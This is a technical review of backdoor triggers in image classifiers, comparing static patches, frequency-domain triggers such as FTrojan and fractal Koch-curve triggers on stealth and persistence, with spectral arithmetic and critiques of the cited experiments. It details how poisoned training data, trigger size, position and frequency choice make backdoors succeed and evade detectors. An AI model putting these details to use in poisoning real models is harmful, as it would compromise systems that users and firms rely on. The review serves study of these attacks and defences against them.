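# Frequency-domain, multi-scale and static patch triggers in image-classifier backdoors: stealth and reliability compared

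## Backdoor triggers and how they are measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in an image classifier during training. The classifier works as its users expect unless an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose in advance. In the usual case, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes, the classifier assigns every image containing the trigger to one target class, whatever else the image shows. The first demonstrations date from 2017, and many later attacks differ from them mainly in using triggers designed to be harder to notice.

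Most attackers in this literature plant the backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. Suppose a firm gathers 40,000 labelled photographs to train a traffic sign classifier. One supplier takes 400 photographs of assorted signs, puts a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, and relabels them all "speed limit". Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to fit the labels as closely as possible, without distinguishing correct labels from false ones. The 400 photographs have little in common except the square, so the easiest way to fit them is to associate the square with the "speed limit" label. The network still learns to read signs properly from the other 39,600, so it scores well when the firm tests it on ordinary photographs without the square. But it classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the photograph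 has a white square in the corner.

### Who controls what

The supplier in this example controls only part of the data. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call this partial control in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. Under full control, the attacker trains the model, typically as a contractor to whom the user has outsourced the work, and can choose the data, labels, training procedure and loss function. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) refer to the supply-chain setting, in which they include attackers who edit the weights directly.

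Users who receive a finished model can observe its inputs and outputs, test it on their own clean images and sometimes inspect its weights, but they cannot search the training data. An honest trainer who gets data from a malicious supplier can search it, and anyone who looks will notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Some attackers therefore leave labels alone and alter only images that already belong to the target class, which makes the backdoor harder to plant. Relabelling is still more common, according to *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of patch triggers.

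### Three families of trigger

The static patch trigger is a fixed block of pixels at the same spot in every image. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced it in *BadNets*, first by brightening a few pixels in the corner of handwritten digits and then by adding triggers to American traffic signs, including a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Their network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on untouched images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, and a gap of 0.7 points is unlikely to make a user suspicious during ordinary testing.

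Frequency-domain triggers are based on spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. It is low in a clear sky and high in a picket fence or a cat's fur. One can build any image by adding together striped patterns, some broad and some fine, and the image's spectrum lists how much of each pattern it contains. The cosine transform, a standard calculation, converts pixels into this spectrum and back. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies because colours mostly change gradually and sharp edges are scarce.

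A frequency-domain trigger changes selected frequency coefficients of an image. Each coefficient sets the strength of a striped pattern that covers the whole transformed area, so changing one slightly alters almost every pixel in that area. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) used this property to build the FTrojan attack in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*. They change the image's colour components but not its brightness, because the eye is less sensitive to colour. Choosing a frequency band involves a compromise. People tend to miss high-frequency changes, which affect fine detail, but blurring can remove them. Low-frequency changes survive blurring but look wrong if they are too strong.

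A multi-scale trigger has structure at several sizes. Designers make these triggers with wavelets, which separate an image's content by position and fineness of detail, with blurred copies of an image, or with fractals. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) mixes a second image into the wavelet representation of a remote-sensing picture and discards the second image's finest detail. Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, use the Koch curve, a line made by repeatedly adding a smaller triangular bump to every straight segment, so that each part resembles the whole. They chose it for federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their images and several attackers can each plant a piece of the trigger. A piece of an ordinary patch is a weaker signal than the full patch, but they argue that a piece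 of a Koch curve keeps much of the strength of the whole. A follow-up from an overlapping group, *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), claims that fractal patterns spread their energy over many frequency bands, while static triggers concentrate theirs in a few.

The trigger families overlap. The Koch-curve trigger is a half-transparent pattern in a fixed region of the image, so it is also a kind of patch. The wavelet trigger is closely related to frequency-domain triggers, since both alter a representation of the image that separates coarse detail from fine. If a fractal trigger outperforms a white square, part of the difference may therefore be due to its transparency or size rather than its fractal shape.

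### Test images and networks

A handful of datasets and network designs recur throughout the experiments.

- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes of everyday object and animal.
- GTSRB, a German traffic sign collection, has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of 43 kinds of sign.
- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs from which researchers cut subsets of their own: FTrojan's designers drew 16 classes at 224 pixels square, Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64, and two results "on ImageNet" may have little in common.
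- ResNet is a convolutional network, one that slides small filters across the image, with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers.
- VGG is a plainer stack of convolutional layers without the shortcuts.
- A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and learns how much weight each tile should give to the others.

An attack's success can depend heavily on the network's design. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on all three designs with CIFAR-10. WaNet, which bends the image very slightly, succeeded on 98.5% of triggered images with a ResNet but only 22.1% with a small vision transformer. The BadNets patch succeeded on 100% with both. Its success on the transformer fits poorly with the suggestion, which Wang and colleagues repeat from earlier work in their structure-aware paper, that transformers may suppress local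 patterns.

### The scores

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Guo and colleagues leave out images that already belong to that class, because a model without a backdoor would assign them to it too. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger, judged by how far it is from the accuracy of a model of the same design trained without poisoned images. Poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger, which is 1% for the 400 photographs in 40,000.

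An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the poisoning rate and trigger size, because it depends on both. On Imagenette, another small subset of ImageNet, Tajalli and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% for the BadNets patch at a poisoning rate of 5% and 86.7% at 0.3%. Trigger size can have a larger effect. In one CIFAR-10 setting with a ResNet and 1% poisoning, Abad and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 40% to more than 90% when the side of the patch grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width.

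PSNR and SSIM measure how closely a triggered image matches the original. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared difference between matching pixels on a decibel scale, where an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and reaches 1 for identical images. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured 40.9 decibels and 0.995 for FTrojan, and 23.8 decibels and 0.941 for a white block in the corner, so the block's squared error was roughly fifty times larger. The two scores can diverge, as they did on ImageNet, where FTrojan kept a PSNR of 37.7 decibels but its SSIM fell to 0.727.

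Neither score measures whether a person would notice the trigger. Both summarise a whole image in one number, but a patch changes a few pixels a lot, while a frequency-domain trigger changes nearly all of them slightly. Tajalli and colleagues point out that small patches can score well on measures of total change but score poorly on a measure of the largest change to any single pixel.

Detection rate is the share of triggered images that a detector flags. It should be reported with the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flagged every image would score 100%. For example, Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on raw pixels as a baseline for their spectral detector, which uses an image's frequency spectrum. They tested the raw-pixel detector on PubFig, a set of face photographs, with half the test images clean and half triggered. It flagged 72% of the images with BadNets patches, but its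 overall accuracy was only 53%, so it must also have flagged about two thirds of the clean faces.

### Stealth

"Stealthy" can mean that a person who looks at the image notices nothing. It can mean that a detector which reads images, as pixels or as spectra, cannot tell the triggered ones from the rest. Or it can mean that a defence which examines the trained model, through its weights or its internal responses, finds nothing out of place. (Some authors also call a backdoor stealthy when clean accuracy holds up, but that is better treated as a cost of the attack.)

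Xu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that attacks designed to be inconspicuous in the image, or in the network's internal responses, still concentrated the backdoor in a few prominent neurons. Defences that prune or retrain the network could exploit this. They suspect that a trigger that changes fewer pixels has to provoke a stronger reaction inside the network to change the predicted class.

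Tajalli and colleagues measured this disagreement by ranking 76 backdoored ResNets on how much the trigger changed the image and on how concentrated the backdoor was in the network's internal channels, using several measures of each. Within a dataset, the average correlation between the two kinds of ranking was −0.28, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Less visible triggers therefore had a weak tendency to produce more concentrated backdoors. None of the ten attacks in the study uses a fractal or sets its trigger in the frequency domain, so the result may not hold for those families. Even so, a trigger that is hard to see can't be presumed to leave little trace in the model.

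A backdoor can also appear stealthy in these measurements because it never took hold. BppAttack, which coarsens an image's colours, reached an attack success rate of 73.6% on Imagenette at a poisoning rate of 5%, and the measured distance between triggered and clean images inside the network was 1.34. At 0.3% poisoning, the distance fell to 0.04 and the attack success rate to 1%.

### Persistence

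Persistence can refer to the trigger in the image or to the backdoor in the model. Guo and colleagues use "trigger robustness" to mean that the trigger still works after someone shifts, blurs, compresses or rephotographs the image, and "backdoor robustness" to mean that the backdoor remains after further training, attempted repair, or, in federated learning, after a server averages the attacker's contribution with everyone else's.

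*BadNets* contains early tests of whether a trigger works when photographed and whether a backdoor survives retraining. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, though they tested only one sign. To test the backdoor, they retrained the final layers of the American network on Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor scored 70.2% on triggered signs, so part of the backdoor had survived. The larger loss of about 25 points in their abstract matches a version in which they had strengthened the neurons responsible for the backdoor before retraining, which also lowered accuracy on clean signs somewhat.

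A trigger can do well on one measure of stealth or persistence and badly on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that two triggers are tested on the traffic signs again. One is the white square and the other is a faint, fine ripple across the whole photograph, and both start with an attack success rate of 99%. Volunteers pick out nine in ten photographs with the square, but do no better than guessing with the ripple. A spectral detector flags 60% of the squares and 97% of the ripples, with equally few false alarms. After a light blur, the square works on 96% of images and the ripple on 15%. After the firm retrains both models on clean photographs, the square works on 20% of unblurred images and the ripple on 90%. The ripple would seem stealthier and more persistent in a paper that reported only the volunteer and retraining results, as would the square in one that reported only the detector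 and blur results.

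## What signal analysis shows about patch, frequency and fractal patterns

Backdoor researchers can compare a white-square trigger with a faint ripple before training a network by calculating how each changes an image's pixels and frequency spectrum. To get the spectrum, they mostly use the two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses.

### The cosine transform

The transform works on one channel of an image at a time, such as its red values. Take a channel N pixels square and write x(m, n) for the value in row m and column n, counting from zero. To find how much of a given striped pattern the channel contains, multiply every pixel by the pattern's value at that point and add up the products:

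$$X(j,k)=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,c_j(m)\,c_k(n),\qquad c_k(n)=a_k\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}$$

Here $a_0=\sqrt{1/N}$, and $a_k=\sqrt{2/N}$ for every other k. The indices j and k count half-waves down and across the image. Coefficient (0, 0) belongs to a flat pattern and gives the overall brightness, while (0, 1) belongs to a single gradual change from left to right. In a 32-pixel image the highest coefficient, (31, 31), belongs to a pattern that flips between light and dark at almost every pixel. The inverse transform rebuilds the channel by adding the patterns together, each at its measured strength:

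$$x(m,n)=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}X(j,k)\,c_j(m)\,c_k(n)$$

With these constants the transform conserves energy, which here means the sum of squared values:

$$\sum_{m,n}x(m,n)^2=\sum_{j,k}X(j,k)^2$$

Wang and colleagues' FTrojan paper gives the constant as $2/\sqrt{N}$, which would break this equality. This is probably a misprint, since $\sqrt{2/N}$ reproduces the paper's image-quality scores.

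The transform is also linear, so when an attacker adds a pattern to a photograph, the pattern's coefficients add to the photograph's. The energy of the change is the same whether measured in pixels or in coefficients.

Each coefficient is a weighted sum of all the pixels, and vice versa, with the weights given by cosines. In a 32×32 image, none of these cosines is exactly zero at any pixel, so changing one pixel changes all 1,024 coefficients, and changing one coefficient changes all 1,024 pixels. The transform preserves the total energy of a change, so a change spread over many values must be small in each. For example, raising one pixel by 128 levels is a change of 16,384 units of energy, an average of 16 per coefficient, so a typical coefficient moves by only about 4.

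### A block and a ripple on a grey square

Two attackers each start with a 32×32 channel of uniform mid-grey (level 127 on a 0–255 scale). One paints a 4×4 white block in the corner. The other adds 30 to two cosine coefficients, one in the middle of the frequency range and one at the very top.

The block raises 16 pixels by 128 levels each, so the change has an energy (the sum of squared pixel changes) of 16 × 128² = 262,144. Dividing by the image's 1,024 pixels gives a mean squared error of 256 and a PSNR of $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, or 24.0 decibels. Changing the two coefficients by 30 each has an energy of 2 × 30² = 1,800. Each coefficient's pattern has a peak height of 2/N, or one sixteenth, so a change of 30 moves no pixel by more than 1.9 levels, and the two together move no pixel by more than 3.75.

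| | White block | Two coefficients of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | nearly all of 1,024 |
| Largest change to a pixel | 128 levels | under 4 levels |
| Cosine coefficients changed | 841 | 2 |
| Energy of the change | 262,144 | 1,800 |
| Mean squared error | 256 | 1.76 |
| PSNR | 24.0 dB | 45.7 dB |

The ripple has about 1/146 of the block's energy. On real CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues measured a PSNR of 23.8 decibels for a BadNets block of this size and 45.7 for a version of FTrojan that alters the red, green and blue channels directly. The arithmetic also works for their larger photographs, where they changed every 32-pixel tile and raised the coefficients to 50. It gives 41.2 decibels, and they report 41.3 on the PubFig faces and 40.4 on ImageNet. The PSNR of a fixed-frequency trigger therefore depends almost entirely on the amplitude its designer chose.

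They describe the red-green-blue version as lower in fidelity than their default, which alters only colour components. But their PSNR figures on CIFAR-10 are higher for the red-green-blue version, at 45.7 against 40.9, probably because converting a change in the colour components back to red, green and blue enlarges it, most of all in the blue. The default may still look better to a person, but PSNR doesn't measure this because it treats the three channels alike.

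About 82% of the block's energy falls in the 64 lowest-frequency coefficients of its 841, those with both indices below 8, because brightening a corner of the image is a coarse change. About 8% falls in coefficients with at least one index of 16 or more, but that is still about 20,000 units, eleven times the energy of the entire ripple. Only at the single highest frequency is the ripple shown to be stronger, with a coefficient of 30 compared with about 0.3 for the block.

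Wang and colleagues claim in their structure-aware paper that static triggers concentrate their energy in a few bands. This description fits a fixed-frequency trigger, which occupies two coefficients, but it fits a pixel block badly. Pixel blocks and photographs both have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the block's low-frequency energy is weak support for the claim.

### The spectrum of photographs

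The average squared coefficients of many photographs fall steadily with frequency, roughly as 1/f^α. At α = 2, a tenfold increase in frequency reduces power to a hundredth. In a paper on early vision, van Hateren credits Field with showing in 1987 that the power spectra of several natural images fall as 1/f². He notes that Burton and Moorhead found similar results, as did Huang and Turcotte for satellite images of the Earth's surface.

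Later measurements agree more on the shape of the curve than on its steepness. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2, averaged over many 128-pixel patches, and the line stayed straight over at least a tenfold range of frequency. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses a collection with an exponent of 1.81. In *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, Randono (2025) found a fall closer to 1/f³ in 96-pixel greyscale pictures from STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals.

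A trigger stands out much more in the spectrum if α is 3 than if it is 2. In an idealised 32×32 photograph whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels and whose spectrum follows the law exactly, the highest-frequency coefficient has an average energy of about 170 with α = 2 and only about 9 with α = 3. The ripple adds 900 there, which multiplies the average energy by about six with α = 2 and by about a hundred with α = 3, although it changes every pixel by less than four levels. Adding the block would raise the energy of all the coefficients with an index of 16 or more by about 5% with α = 2 and by more than half with α = 3. A trigger can be faint to the eye but prominent in the spectrum because a photograph has so little energy at high frequencies.

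### Edges, blends and noise

Zeng and colleagues plotted average spectra for a range of existing triggers and found excess energy at high frequencies in all of them, on both small and large images. They attribute this excess to the pattern itself or to the way the attacker inserts it.

Brightness jumps at the border of a white square patch. Low-frequency waves alone cannot add up to such a jump, so the patch's spectrum includes many high-frequency ones. Zeng and colleagues write the patched image as the trigger plus the original with the patch area blanked out. The change to the image's spectrum therefore depends a little on what the patch covers, and a white square on a white wall barely changes the spectrum.

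Random noise that is independent at each pixel adds the same average energy to every coefficient. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels adds 16 to each. In the idealised photograph with α = 3, this is negligible beside the energies of the lowest-frequency coefficients, which are in the hundreds of thousands, but it nearly triples the energy of the highest-frequency coefficient. Some "invisible" triggers are optimised perturbations that, like this noise, have strong high-frequency content.

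The high-frequency excess is harder to explain in the Blend attack, which mixes a faint copy of another picture into each image. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to the combination of two unrelated images, which could make neighbouring pixels differ more. But blending is linear, so if two unrelated photographs have equally steep spectra, their weighted sum has on average a spectrum of the same steepness, only scaled down. An excess requires either a second picture with relatively more fine detail than the first or a non-linear step, such as clipping values above 255. Zeng and colleagues blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon, whose hard outlines may account for much of the excess.

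Generative networks can also leave high-frequency traces when attackers use them to produce triggers such as artificial smiles. These networks build a large image by enlarging smaller internal ones, which creates fine-scale artifacts.

All of this can be avoided. Zeng and colleagues also built a smooth trigger by filtering out fine detail at each step of its design, and images containing it had average spectra much like those of clean photographs.

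### Wavelets

A cosine coefficient measures how much of a frequency an image contains, but not where that frequency occurs. Wavelet coefficients capture both approximately. A wavelet is a short oscillation whose values sum to zero and whose energy is one. The wavelet transform compares it with the image at many positions and several sizes.

*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* explains that software computes a wavelet transform with a pair of filters. Low-pass filtering keeps a coarse version of the image, called the approximation, and high-pass filtering keeps the horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail missing from it. Applying the filters again to the approximation gives the next level, with half the resolution in each direction. The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, needs only sums and differences of neighbouring pixels.

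If the 4×4 block lines up with the grid, it changes only ten Haar coefficients, compared with 841 cosine coefficients. Its pixels are identical within every 2×2 and 4×4 cell, so the detail coefficients at the two finest levels don't change. The ten that do change are three detail coefficients at each of the three coarser levels and the final approximation coefficient. The ripple's highest-frequency component, by contrast, alters all 256 of the finest diagonal Haar coefficients. Whether either trigger is compact or diffuse therefore depends on the patterns used to measure it.

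The remote-sensing attack mixes only the approximations of the two images, so it adds no fine detail. With more levels of decomposition, it changes only the very lowest frequencies. This removes the most obvious source of excess high-frequency energy, but the ratio of high- to low-frequency energy can still change. If the attacker gives the second image a weight of 10%, and the two images are unrelated and have similar contrast, the low-frequency energy falls on average to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 of its former value. The high-frequency energy stays the same, so the ratio rises by about a fifth.

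### Self-similarity and the Koch curve

A fractal's parts resemble the whole, a property called self-similarity. The resemblance can be exact, as in a geometric construction, or only statistical, as in a coastline, where an enlarged part has the same general roughness as the whole but doesn't repeat any particular bay.

An iterated function system defines exact self-similarity. It is a set of maps, each of which shrinks the plane and may also rotate and shift it, together with the one shape that equals the union of its own shrunken copies:

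$$S=\varphi_1(S)\cup\varphi_2(S)\cup\dots\cup\varphi_M(S)$$

The Koch curve uses four maps, each of which shrinks the curve to a third of its size. Two of the copies lie flat at the ends, and the other two meet at 60 degrees to form the bump in the middle.

The fractal dimension measures how quickly detail accumulates as one looks closer. For a shape made of k copies, each scaled by a factor β, Cherny, Anitas and colleagues (2019), in *The structure of deterministic mass and surface fractals*, give the rule

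$$k\beta^{D}=1$$

A straight line consists of three copies of itself at one third of the size, so its dimension D is 1. A square consists of nine such copies, so D is 2. The Koch curve consists of four copies, so D = log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26, which is closer to a line than to a filled area. Three Koch curves joined around a triangle form the Koch snowflake. Each round of construction lengthens its perimeter by a third, so the perimeter grows without limit, while the area approaches 8/5 of the original triangle's.

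A trigger in a real image has room for only a few rounds of the Koch construction. In their Koch-curve paper, Wang and colleagues resize the trigger to between 10% and 15% of the image's width, which is three to five pixels on CIFAR-10. The straight segments of a five-pixel Koch curve are 1.7 pixels long after one round and 0.6 after two, so at most one round of bumps survives the resizing, and even that will be blurry. In a 224-pixel image, the trigger is up to 34 pixels wide and has room for about three rounds. Cherny and colleagues note that any physical fractal follows its power law only between the size of its smallest part and the size of the whole. On CIFAR-10, that range is less than a factor of five, which is too narrow to distinguish a fractal from many other small shapes.

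### Can a power-law spectrum hide a trigger?

In the structure-aware paper, Wang and colleagues argue that fractal triggers are statistically stealthy because their energy is spread broadly across the spectrum, following a power law. They conclude that such patterns can, under certain conditions, evade detectors based on spectra or other statistics. That conclusion also depends on the assumptions that photographs have power-law spectra and that an image with a fractal added to it will therefore look typical.

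The assumption about photographs holds for averages. Spectral curves look smooth when researchers average over many pictures, and usually over all directions as well. But a detector that screens incoming images has to judge them one at a time, and a single picture's spectrum is much rougher. Most of the individual spectra Randono plots have a bright cross through the centre, which comes partly from horizons, tree trunks and buildings, but mainly from the mismatch between opposite edges of the frame. Randono masked out the cross before fitting the power law.

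It is less clear how much the slope varies between images. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) describes the exponents as varying only slightly from image to image. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports −2.0 ± 0.1 across fifteen patches, though all came from one photograph. Nevado, Turiel and Parga (2000), in *Scene dependence of the non-gaussian scaling properties of natural images*, found that exponents differed between scenes, but they measured changes in contrast rather than the power spectrum. The overall slope therefore seems fairly stable, while individual coefficients scatter widely around it. That scatter helps an attacker by masking a small addition to any one coefficient, but it helps less if the same addition recurs in every triggered image and a detector can learn it.

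An attacker would benefit from a pattern whose spectrum has the same slope as that of the photographs, because adding it would raise every frequency in proportion, much like a slight increase in contrast. White noise has a broad spectrum, but it spreads its energy evenly and so leaves an excess at high frequencies. The Koch shape does not automatically have the right slope either. Cherny and colleagues study how X-rays and neutrons scatter from fractal particles. The scattered intensity is the squared Fourier transform of the particle's shape, so the same formulas describe the spectrum of that shape drawn in an image. For a thin fractal the power falls as 1/f^D, which for a Koch line is 1/f^1.26. For the filled snowflake, Cherny, Anitas and colleagues (2016) derive 1/f^(4−D), or about 1/f^2.74, in *Small-angle scattering from the Cantor surface fractal on the plane*. The line's spectrum is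 considerably flatter than any of the photographic spectra above, so it has proportionally more energy in fine detail. The filled shape's spectrum is closer, with a slope between those of the 1/f² and 1/f³ collections.

Even a perfect match to the power spectrum of photographs would not make a pattern look like part of one. The spectrum omits how the waves line up with one another, which determines where edges and objects appear. Randono generates "cloud noise" with the same power law as a set of photographs, and it looks like clouds. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* points out that mammograms also have power-law spectra, although X-ray images form in an entirely different way. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* recounts an experiment in which Ruderman reduced a collection of greyscale photographs to pure black and white. Anyone would notice the difference in the images,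 but the spectrum barely changed, with its exponent's departure from 2 going from 0.19 to 0.20.

Exact repetition creates a further problem for the attacker. Random fractals have plain power-law spectra, but Cherny and colleagues show in their 2019 review that exact ones have a series of peaks and dips on top of the falling curve. For the Koch snowflake, these ripples recur each time the frequency triples, because the parts shrink by a factor of three. Cherny, Anitas and colleagues found in *Deterministic fractals* (2011) that, for a related class of shapes, the number of ripples equals the number of rounds of construction, so one can work out from the spectrum how a shape was built. In a laboratory sample, variation in particle size and blurring by the instrument can smooth the ripples away. A digital trigger that is identical in every image gets no such smoothing, although one only a few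 pixels wide has too few rounds of construction to produce a clear series.

Wang and colleagues concede the general point in their Koch-curve paper and vary the curve's angles to disguise its regularity. However, their formula puts the peaks at one, two and three times a base frequency, which is the spectrum of a pattern that repeats side by side. A pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller sizes has ripples at equal frequency ratios instead, so their analysis of the disguise starts from the wrong spectrum.

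### Learning and detection

Two triggers of equal energy can have very different attack success rates. When Wang and colleagues moved a trigger of constant magnitude to different frequencies on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 13.7% at coefficient (8, 8) and 99.9% at (28, 28). On traffic signs, (8, 8) gave 77.1%. The trigger has the same energy at each position and changes the pixels by similarly small amounts, so the transform alone does not predict the difference. The difference depends on what the network's filters respond to and on what else in the training images resembles the trigger.

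Detection rates are equally hard to derive from average spectra. Averaging thousands of pictures can reveal an excess of a few per cent that nobody could pick out in a single picture, because the variation between photographs is far larger. A trained detector may do better than this suggests, because it can combine weak evidence from hundreds of coefficients and use their signs as well as their sizes. It may also do worse if the trigger differs from its training examples. Zeng and colleagues trained their detector on clean images and on copies they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends, so a trigger that resembles none of these could escape it even if it produced an obvious peak in the spectrum.

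## Experiments that compare patches with fixed-frequency triggers

Researchers who test a new trigger usually compare it with a single patch of one size, colour and position. The outcome can depend as much on the choice of patch as on the new trigger.

### What makes a patch work

Abad and colleagues pasted black, white or green squares into a corner or the middle of the image and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. The squares' sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width. They tested four convolutional networks (ResNet, VGG, AlexNet and GoogLeNet) on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They repeated each experiment five times and, by their count, trained more than 10,000 backdoored networks.

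All these experiments used transfer learning, which means taking a network already trained on ImageNet, freezing most of its weights and retraining the rest. This saves computing time but leaves fewer weights free to encode a backdoor. When Abad and colleagues froze every layer of AlexNet except the last, the attack success rate was close to 0%, so they had to unfreeze more layers to study the attack.

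Patch size mattered more than the poisoning rate. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the success rate with GoogLeNet rose from about 10% to more than 80% when only the size changed. Once the patch was 8% of the image's width, adding more poisoned images made little difference.

Position also mattered, but its effect was opposite on different datasets. On the digits and CIFAR-10, patches smaller than 8% worked less well in the middle, where three of the four networks had success rates of around 10%. On Tiny-ImageNet, most patches in the corners failed, while those in the middle worked. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in Tiny-ImageNet are often off-centre.

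Colour also affected the success rate. A black square in the corner of a digit image disappears into the black background. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% poisoning and the smallest patch, GoogLeNet's success rate was about 10% for a black square in one corner and almost 90% for a white square in another. No colour or position was best throughout, so a white square in the bottom right corner may work well on one dataset and poorly on another.

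Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in nearly every case. The largest drop was for ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, from 84.0% to 81.9% at 2% poisoning.

Abad and colleagues also tested two faint triggers that cover the whole image: WaNet, which warps the image, and SSBA, which adds a different pattern to each image. At 2% poisoning, the highest success rates were 59% for WaNet and 90% for SSBA, compared with 99% for the patch. At 0.5% poisoning, they were 12% for WaNet and 50% for SSBA. Neither is a frequency-domain trigger, but the results suggest that a faint pattern may need more poisoned images than a patch when most of the network is frozen.

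### How FTrojan works

Wang and colleagues designed FTrojan on the premise that a network can learn a pattern too faint for people to notice. They divide an image into tiles of 32×32 pixels and apply the cosine transform to the two colour channels, leaving the brightness channel alone. In each tile they add a constant (30 for small images, 50 for large ones) to one middle-frequency coefficient, (15, 15), and to the highest-frequency coefficient, (31, 31), then convert the result back to pixels. Using both frequencies is a compromise between low visibility and resistance to blurring.

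FTrojan's transforms are linear, so it adds the same faint texture to every image, apart from differences caused by rounding and clipping. Its trigger is as static as a BadNets patch, but weaker and more spread out.

Wang and colleagues tested FTrojan with 5% poisoning on five datasets: the MNIST digits, German traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10, 16 classes of ImageNet and 60 people from the PubFig faces. The default version's attack success rate ranged from 99.25% on traffic signs to 99.97% on CIFAR-10, and its loss of clean accuracy ranged from 0.04 percentage points on digits to 1.07 on CIFAR-10. They report averages of 98.78% and 0.56 points for this version, but those figures match the averages over all five versions they tested. The default version alone averages 99.67% and 0.71 points.

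The patch baseline was a reimplementation of BadNets with a white 4×4 block in the lower right corner, tested on two of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the block succeeded on 94.80% of triggered images, about five points less than FTrojan. On traffic signs, it succeeded on 84.98%, compared with 99.25% for FTrojan.

Clean accuracy was nearly the same for both attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was 86.01% with the patch and 86.05% with FTrojan, compared with 87.12% for the unpoisoned network. On traffic signs the two attacks differed by 0.12 points. Retraining alone can change a network's accuracy by more than this. Abad and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.47 points for unpoisoned networks on CIFAR-10.

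Wang and colleagues also tried adding the same constants directly to the red, green and blue channels. This version succeeded less often, on 95.99% of CIFAR-10 images and 92.05% of traffic signs. They suggest this is because frequencies are "more messy" in those channels. A simpler explanation is that the trigger was weaker, since its squared error on CIFAR-10 was about a third of the default's. With this version, FTrojan's lead over the patch on CIFAR-10 shrinks to about one percentage point.

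### Why frequency and amplitude matter

Wang and colleagues tested which frequencies a network can learn by moving the trigger to nine other positions in the spectrum and keeping their other settings the same.

| Coefficient | Success, traffic signs | Success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 81.49% | 84.16% | 84.12% |
| (4, 4) | 44.71% | 70.85% | 84.59% |
| (8, 8) | 77.11% | 13.72% | 82.79% |
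| (8, 20) | 94.63% | 96.91% | 85.49% |
| (12, 12) | 96.65% | 90.36% | 86.44% |
| (12, 16) | 91.75% | 99.36% | 86.95% |
| (20, 20) | 95.21% | 99.71% | 85.95% |
| (24, 24) | 94.27% | 99.58% | 86.76% |
| (28, 28) | 98.73% | 99.94% | 86.95% |

Every trigger at a middle or high frequency succeeded on more than 90% of images, and every low-frequency trigger on fewer than 85%. The low-frequency triggers probably did worse because photographs vary so much at low frequencies. In the idealised 1/f² photograph described earlier, coefficient (4, 4) has a standard deviation of about 100 across pictures, so adding 30 gives a value that many ordinary pictures already have. Coefficient (28, 28) has a standard deviation of about 14, so adding 30 makes it unusual. Colour channels generally vary less than brightness, so the actual standard deviations will be smaller, but low frequencies should still vary more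 than high ones.

Small filters probably help as well. A filter three pixels wide can respond to a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but a slow wave barely changes across that width, so the network can detect the wave only by combining information over several layers.

Both explanations predict that, of the two low-frequency positions, (8, 8) should be easier to learn than (4, 4). That was true for traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 the success rate was 14% at (8, 8) and 71% at (4, 4). The paper gives one figure for each position with no measure of spread, so the reversal could be a property of CIFAR-10 or chance variation in one training run.

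The triggers that failed also reduced clean accuracy the most. At (8, 8) on CIFAR-10, the network lost 4.3 points, four times the loss with the default trigger. If a network can't tell triggered images from clean ones, the poisoned images are just mislabeled images, and 5% wrong labels, all for one class, would lower accuracy somewhat. A trigger that the network learns easily lets it fit the false labels without disturbing its other classifications.

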